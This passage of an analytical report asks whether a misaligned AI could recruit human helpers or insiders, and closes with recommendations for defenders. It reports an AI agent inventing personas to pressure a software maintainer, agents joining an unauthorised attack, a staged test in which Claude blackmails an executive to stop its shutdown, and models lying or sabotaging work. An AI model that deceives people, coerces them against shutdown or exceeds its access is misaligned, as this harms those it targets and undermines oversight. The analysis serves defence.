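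Other reports suggest that staff are worried about their own systems. Castro mentions another Axios article, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI, which reported that more capable internal models had led employees to ask whether some could be released safely at all. Employees with such doubts seem more likely to report a suspicious system than to protect it. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that elite researchers are leading a "rebellion" at their companies, so some well-placed staff are prepared to defy an employer. But people may also defy a company because they want it to be more careful, so their defiance doesn't show that they would side with its AI.

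Surveys give a rough indication of whether people who work on AI are unusually sympathetic to it. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 42 per cent of AI practitioners strongly rejected the claim that AI models will ever need protections like human rights. Another 17 per cent rejected it less strongly and 21 per cent were neutral, so the remaining 20 per cent or so presumably accepted it. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2034 were between 25 and 30 per cent.

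On that question, the typical researcher and the typical member of the public hardly differ. This is only slight evidence against the idea that people who work on AI are a hundred times as willing to help it. Volunteers would come from a tiny minority at the extreme, and two groups can have the same median while one has many more people at the extreme. Neither survey was limited to the companies that build the most capable systems, and neither asked respondents what they would do.

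### Willingness and occupation

No survey appears to have both measured whether people would knowingly help an AI system against its developer's wishes and recorded where they work and what they can access. Without one, nobody can say whether insiders are more or less willing than the public to help.

Such a survey would be difficult to do well. If one insider in a thousand were willing, researchers would have to question about 3,000 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one. There may be fewer people than that in the relevant jobs. Willing insiders would also have to admit it, which could end their careers.

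Researchers can use a list experiment to ask a sensitive question without anyone having to reveal their own answer. Half the participants see a few harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with a list that contains those statements plus the sensitive one. The difference between the two averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement. But the method is imprecise. With 1,500 people in each half, chance alone could easily move the result by several percentage points, which would hide a true figure of 0.1 per cent.

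Even an honest answer might soon be out of date, because people can change their minds. Most American spies decided to spy only after taking their jobs.

The public record of people who support AI systems is probably a misleading sample too. It tends to leave out those with the most to lose, whereas spy databases leave out most volunteers with nothing to sell. A retired person can post a chatbot's manifesto under her own name and face nothing worse than teasing, but someone who maintains an AI company's security systems has good reason to keep such feelings private.

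A few people who work in AI could be among Lopez's 10,000 cases without anyone noticing. If one AI user in a thousand works in AI, and such people are as likely as anyone else to follow a chatbot persona, about ten of the cases would involve someone who works in AI. Reddit accounts rarely name their owner's employer, so those ten could be posting openly without anyone knowing what they do. Other AI workers might have the same kind of relationship with a chatbot and never post about it.

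Hidden supporters may not exist, and outsiders couldn't distinguish a company with three silent sympathisers from a company with none, at least until one of them acted. Developers could find out more, because they can often read what people write to their models. They could count how many users offer, without being asked, to help a system escape its developer's control. They might also know where those users work if they are business customers or the developer's own staff. This monitoring would raise privacy problems and miss anyone who guessed that the developer was reading.

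## Whether an AI would still have to recruit particular people

A misaligned AI could probably get common tasks and many skilled ones done without recruiting any particular person. It might also avoid such recruitment for acts that require the authority of a particular position, but only if it already had that authority, tricked somebody who had it, or happened to hear from one of the few people who hold the position and want to help.

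### Tasks that many people can do

For a common task, the main limit on volunteers is where they live. Suppose again that one AI user in 100,000 would knowingly help. A city with two million users would have about 20 such people, but a town with 20,000 users would have only an 18 per cent chance of having at least one. An AI that needed a parcel moved in that town within a few hours would probably have to pay a stranger, perhaps through a site like RentAHuman. It would still have no reason to recruit a particular resident, because any adult with a free hour could do the job.

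For skilled tasks, the number of qualified volunteers depends largely on how rare the skill is. At that rate, a common skill would yield dozens of volunteers, but one that only 10,000 people have would yield an expected 0.1 volunteers, or roughly a one in ten chance of finding anyone. An AI that ran short of skilled volunteers could try to recruit a specialist or teach some of the many volunteers who lack the skill.

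### Coaching volunteers who lack the skill

AI coaching has helped novices much more with problems on a screen than with work at a laboratory bench. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through five tasks, alone and without a teacher. Together the tasks modelled the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

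AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it, but the gap was just small enough that chance might explain it. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so they could not rule out slight harm, but a very large benefit was unlikely. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

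Bad advice held the novices back, as did their lack of hands-on experience. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently been wrong. The advice had become more accurate by 2026, so the trial probably understates how much a current system could help a beginner. But the transcripts can't show how many more novices would have succeeded with better advice.

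AI helped novices far more with biology problems they could do at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of such problems. Those using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with AI beat the experts, who had no AI and at most half an hour for each question. But the AI models often did better alone than the novices using them.

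That last result makes coaching less useful to a misaligned AI than the headline figure suggests. If the AI can answer the question better alone, it doesn't need a novice to answer it. It needs people for physical work, and the measured benefit of coaching for that work was small.

The evidence from computer security is more mixed. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, in which 157 people tried to complete three simulated attacks from start to finish. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks with or without AI, and most of the measured gains were too small to distinguish from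 chance. AI helped novices most with the opening questions, which suggests that it was better at helping them start than at helping them finish.

Half of the participants with AI also found that the model sometimes refused to answer. A misaligned AI coaching volunteers would presumably not refuse, and the models in the trial, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are well behind current models. Both points suggest that the trial understates how much coaching could achieve.

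A volunteer coached by an AI may also remain dependent on it. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues had 573 consultants attempt data-science problems outside their skills. Those with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it, but lower than data scientists. Afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions without it. A volunteer who depended on the AI this way would need to keep going back to it, which would give the developer more chances to notice. They would also be stuck if the developer cut off the conversation.

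Competence also includes keeping secrets and recognising trouble coming, and none of these trials measured whether a coached person could do either. Coaching might at least prevent the crudest mistakes. For example, a sailor named Michael Tobias tried to sell stolen code cards to the US Secret Service, and a chatbot could have told him that it is a law enforcement agency.

Coaching cannot give a volunteer authority, because an organisation has to grant it. Suppose an AI taught a volunteer everything that the maintainer of a software project knows. The volunteer could then judge a proposed change as well as the maintainer, but still could not accept it, because the website hosting the code checks whose account is giving approval. At most, the new skill might help the volunteer get a job that came with the authority.

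### When the AI is the insider

An AI that already has access to an organisation's systems may not need a human insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo largely from the safety group Apollo Research, reduces insider risk to authorised access and actions that can do damage. An AI system can have both. The memo reports that GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, has reached more than 1.3 million users, and that AI agents built on it can work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data. Other models run on classified networks.

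A system with that kind of access could directly read what the KGB needed Walker or Ames to hand over. In tests, AI models have lied to their operators, sabotaged work and tried to gain unauthorised access. Pistillo and colleagues caution that behaviour in a test designed to provoke it does not show what a model will do in ordinary use, but they still recommend checking such systems as rigorously as the cleared staff who work beside them are checked.

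AI systems can also get help from one another. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator. On a much smaller scale, an AI agent in the AISI incident made what was in effect an open call, leaving public messages that offered to collaborate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

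However, an AI's access to one organisation's systems does not extend to another's, and permission to read files does not include permission to approve payments. If organisations give AI systems the routine permissions first, they will reserve the acts they consider most important for people, and few people have the authority to carry those out. Wider access would therefore reduce how often a misaligned AI needed human help, but the help it still needed would more often have to come from particular people.

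### People who do not know whom they are helping

Someone whose job gives them access can also help an AI without meaning to. The American government's definition of an insider threat, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, covers harm that people do "wittingly or unwittingly". The three people who set fire to the London warehouse did not know that they were working for Russia, and an official could similarly approve a request without knowing that it came from an AI.

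An AI that deceives people needs only someone who would grant a request that looks routine, rather than someone who would knowingly help a misaligned AI. Suppose 500 people hold a post and one in a hundred of them would grant such a request. On average, five would grant it, and the chance that at least one would is over 99 per cent. If the AI instead needed knowing help, and the share willing to give it were one in 100,000, the same as among AI users, the chance of finding at least one willing person among the 500 would be about 0.5 per cent.

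An AI inside an organisation might need neither volunteers nor recruits. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, describes the CIA's plans to build AI "co-workers" into the software its analysts use. The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that they would "help draft key judgments". Graves points out that such a system would decide which reports deserved attention before an analyst had read any. She compares it to Philby, who not only stole secrets but also worked where British intelligence formed its view of the Soviet Union. Someone who acted on a slanted summary from the system would be using real authority in good faith, without knowing they were helping the AI.

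Graves wants agencies to prepare for that possibility, but she does not say it has happened. Analysts have other sources of information, and they may notice when a summary leaves out a report they have seen.

Unwitting help also has limits that willing help does not. Someone who thinks a request is routine will not take a risk for it or improvise when something goes wrong, and will probably stop once the purpose becomes clear. Unwitting help therefore suits a single act that looks ordinary, but not a long collaboration. It should work worst for the most dangerous acts, since few organisations treat those as routine. The AI would also still have to target particular people, because unless it controls what people see, it has to work out who can grant the request and then reach that person.

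### Waiting for access, or borrowing it

A large group of volunteers without access might produce a few people with it, if enough of them applied for the right jobs. For example, if 100 volunteers applied and one in ten were hired, ten would hold useful posts. This is the strongest reason to think that numbers could make up for a lack of access, because volunteers could become insiders without any existing insider being willing to help.

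The delay is a problem because the AI may be gone before the volunteers are in place. Suppose, using invented figures, that getting hired and trusted takes 18 months, and that each month there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer retrains or withdraws the AI. The chance that the AI is still there at the end is 0.9¹⁸, or about 15 per cent, so the ten new insiders would most likely have no AI to help. The odds would be much better for an AI expected to survive for years, or for one whose successors shared its goals, although the volunteers would have no easy way to tell whether the successors did.

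Vetting makes the wait both longer and riskier. For classified work, the United States judges applicants against common guidelines, keeps checking them after they are hired and monitors what they do on classified networks. Someone loyal only to an AI might still pass, but even ordinary companies watch new staff more closely than long-serving staff, and few let a newcomer approve anything important.

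A volunteer could get access through a friend or relative who already has it, as spies have often done. This avoids the wait and the vetting, but the AI would then rely on an amateur, probably with some coaching, to recruit one particular person.

### Approaching chosen people online

AI systems have already targeted particular people because of what those people could do. In the AISI incident, the AI agent looked into who maintained the software project, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer for approval, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It apparently found that its plan depended on a human decision, so it went to someone who could make that decision instead of waiting for a volunteer.

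A staged test by the AI company Anthropic in June 2025 shows something similar. According to Graves, the company gave its model Claude control of a fictional firm's email account. Claude learned from the messages that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and was about to shut it down, and it threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most of the 16 models Anthropic tested, from various companies, showed some tendency to blackmail in such scenarios, though Anthropic has since reported a rate "near zero" for one of its own models. The test was about coercion, and Kyle was not real, so it doesn't show whether a real executive would have given in.

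Whether such approaches could succeed regularly is disputed. Cunliffe (2023), in *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage*, concludes that online contact would do very little to help American and British services recruit senior officials living in Moscow and Beijing. He calls the obstacle a "tradecraft paradox". Any contact in those cities is dangerous, so an officer needs good reason to trust a candidate before making it, but the officer has few ways to develop that trust without safe contact.

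Messaging people online is still dangerous, because the Russian and Chinese governments monitor and store so much of what their citizens write. Cunliffe cites a case from Chinese state media in which a foreign recruiter called Feige ran a low-ranking source for several years through a Chinese messaging service. Once the authorities had narrowed their investigation, they used Feige's old messages to identify about forty other suspected spies.

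Cunliffe is much less pessimistic about easier targets. In 2017, Germany's domestic security service accused China of targeting more than 10,000 Germans through networks such as LinkedIn and said the approaches were hard to distinguish from ordinary professional contact. That figure counts everyone China allegedly targeted, whether or not they agreed to anything.

SCSP, the American policy group behind *The Digital Case Officer*, is far more optimistic about recruiting online. It expects an AI to keep up a light conversation with a candidate for months, forget nothing and adjust its tone to the candidate's mood. It bases this partly on workshops with former intelligence officers and people from the AI industry. Its proposal includes an AI-written story, set in 2028, in which the recruitment of a disaffected foreign researcher goes very smoothly. An AI system finds the researcher and chats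 with them for a week, and then a human officer takes over.

A misaligned AI would have no human officer to take over from it. SCSP itself doubts that an algorithm can build the trust a person needs before betraying their country, and it warns that a source who discovered they had risked their life for a machine might stop cooperating. Some people would presumably mind less, such as those already attached to a chatbot, but an AI that chose its targets by their posts could not count on those targets being among them.

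Cunliffe and SCSP disagree less than they seem to. SCSP focuses mainly on how many conversations an AI could hold, while Cunliffe asks whether any of them could stay secret. Holding more conversations does nothing to keep them secret, and SCSP agrees that surveillance has made traditional spying methods nearly impossible to use safely in some places.

The staff of an AI company resemble Cunliffe's easier targets in that many have public profiles and anyone can write to them. But the AI's own position is more like that of an officer in Moscow, because its developer may be storing everything it writes. Much therefore depends on whether a misaligned AI can communicate without its developer seeing. If it cannot, the months of conversation that SCSP describes would mostly leave a long record that investigators could use.

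There is little evidence yet on whether an AI could persuade someone to take a serious risk. Researchers have run randomised trials of AI and political persuasion, but people risk very little by changing their minds about a policy. SCSP cites a survey by the security company McAfee in which more than one in three people said they knew someone who had been approached in an online scam by a chatbot posing as a real person. This shows that criminals think the method is worth trying, but not how often it works.

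The AISI incident is better evidence because it involved real people, but it is only one incident. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in a secure environment built for that purpose. Software maintainers are used to strangers offering them code, so they may be harder to fool than most people with authority. AISI did not find the outcome very reassuring. It said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on somebody being alert. It was also not certain when the AI agent had understood that the people were real.

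### How quickly approaches become dangerous

Even if an AI were persuasive, the people it failed to persuade could report it. If each person independently reports an approach with probability q, the chance that none of n people reports it is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows unless q is very small.

| Chance that each person reports | No report after 10 approaches | No report after 30 approaches | No report after 100 approaches |
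|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | Below 0.01% |
| 30% | 3% | Below 0.01% | Almost 0% |

An AI would stop once somebody agreed, so how often people agree also matters. Suppose two people in a hundred would agree, ten would report the approach and the rest would ignore it. If the AI carried on until somebody either agreed or reported it, the chance that agreement came first would be 2/(2 + 10), or one in six. Holding hundreds of conversations at once would bring the result sooner, but it would not make agreement more likely to come first. If twenty in a hundred would report the approach, the AI's chance would fall to 2/22, or about 9 per cent.

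In these sums, a single report is fatal, which sometimes understates the AI's chances. A company may ignore a report, or treat it as one more scam and never connect it with an AI. People also have to recognise an approach before they can report it, and an early conversation may be innocent. The effective value of q could therefore be much lower than the share of people who would disapprove.

On the other hand, reporting a recruitment attempt can do more than end it. Cunliffe describes a Russian operative who tried to pressure an American diplomat by email. The diplomat reported it, and American security officials replied in his name and arranged a meeting with the Russian. A developer could likewise reply to an AI in the name of someone it had contacted, and could also search the AI's logs for everyone else it had contacted.

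### When two people have to approve

Requiring two people to approve an act makes it much less likely that volunteers would be enough. Suppose 500 people hold a certain post, and each has a one in a thousand chance of being willing to help. There is a 39 per cent chance that at least one of them is willing, but only a 9 per cent chance that at least two are.

Even that figure is too high for most real cases, because both people usually have to work in the same place. If the 500 are spread evenly over 25 organisations, the chance that at least one of them has two willing people among its 20 is about 0.5 per cent. And if people in the post are no more willing than one AI user in 100,000, the chance of finding two anywhere among the 500 is about one in 80,000. When the expected number of willing people, λ, is small, the chance of finding one is roughly λ and the chance of finding two is λ²/2.

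Recruiting also gets harder when an AI needs more than one person. With the earlier figures, an AI had a one in six chance of getting one agreement before anyone reported it. Its chance of getting two would be one in 36, or about 3 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the two decisions are independent, which they often won't be. Colleagues can share a grievance or an enthusiasm, and a volunteer can recruit a friend, as Walker did. Probably the most common failure is that the second person trusts the first and approves without reading, so the approval depends on only one person's judgement. An organisation could also undo the protection by letting an AI system give one of the approvals. If that system were misaligned, it would again need only one person, or none if AI systems gave both approvals.

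### Where defenders should put their effort

Too many people can do common and skilled tasks to watch them all, so defences against such help have to be broad. Hiring sites could check who is posting jobs and refuse suspicious ones, and suppliers of dangerous materials could check their customers. Developers could give the public a simple way to report an AI that asks for odd favours. In the cyberattack trial, AI mainly helped the novices get started, so Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies focus on not enabling new would-be attackers. Most of these measures would also help against human criminals, which makes them easier to justify while nobody knows how likely a misaligned AI is to seek help.

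When only people in particular posts can carry out an act, it makes more sense to protect and support those few people. An employer can require a second approval, which helps if the second person really checks. It can also make recruitment attempts easy to report, and the arithmetic suggests that this would be well worth the trouble. People are less likely to report a stranger if they have already replied and expect to be punished for it, so an employer should treat a late but honest report leniently.

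Help with debts or a grievance could matter just as much, since those have led people both to volunteer and to accept a recruiter's offer. Pistillo and colleagues point to American guidance on engaging staff who seem to be "on the path to a hostile, negligent, or damaging act". Such engagement has to feel like support to the employee. Employees who think their employer treats them as suspects may become resentful, which would create the problem the programme was meant to prevent.

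If the AI itself is the insider, safeguards should start with the AI rather than with the public or the staff. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each system in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if the system got past both. Graves recommends that agencies recheck their AI systems periodically, as they already do with cleared staff, and that they know which reports each system helped to write, so that they can reopen the right ones if it proves unreliable. This would help against slanted summaries, which staff loyalty would not prevent.

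Protecting a few hundred people takes far fewer resources than watching a billion, but defenders may not know which few hundred to protect. In the AISI incident, the AI agent pressed the maintainer of a public software project. Governments don't usually vet such maintainers, and many have no employer to give them security advice. To decide which posts to protect, defenders should therefore first list the approvals an AI might need, including those that unpaid people give.
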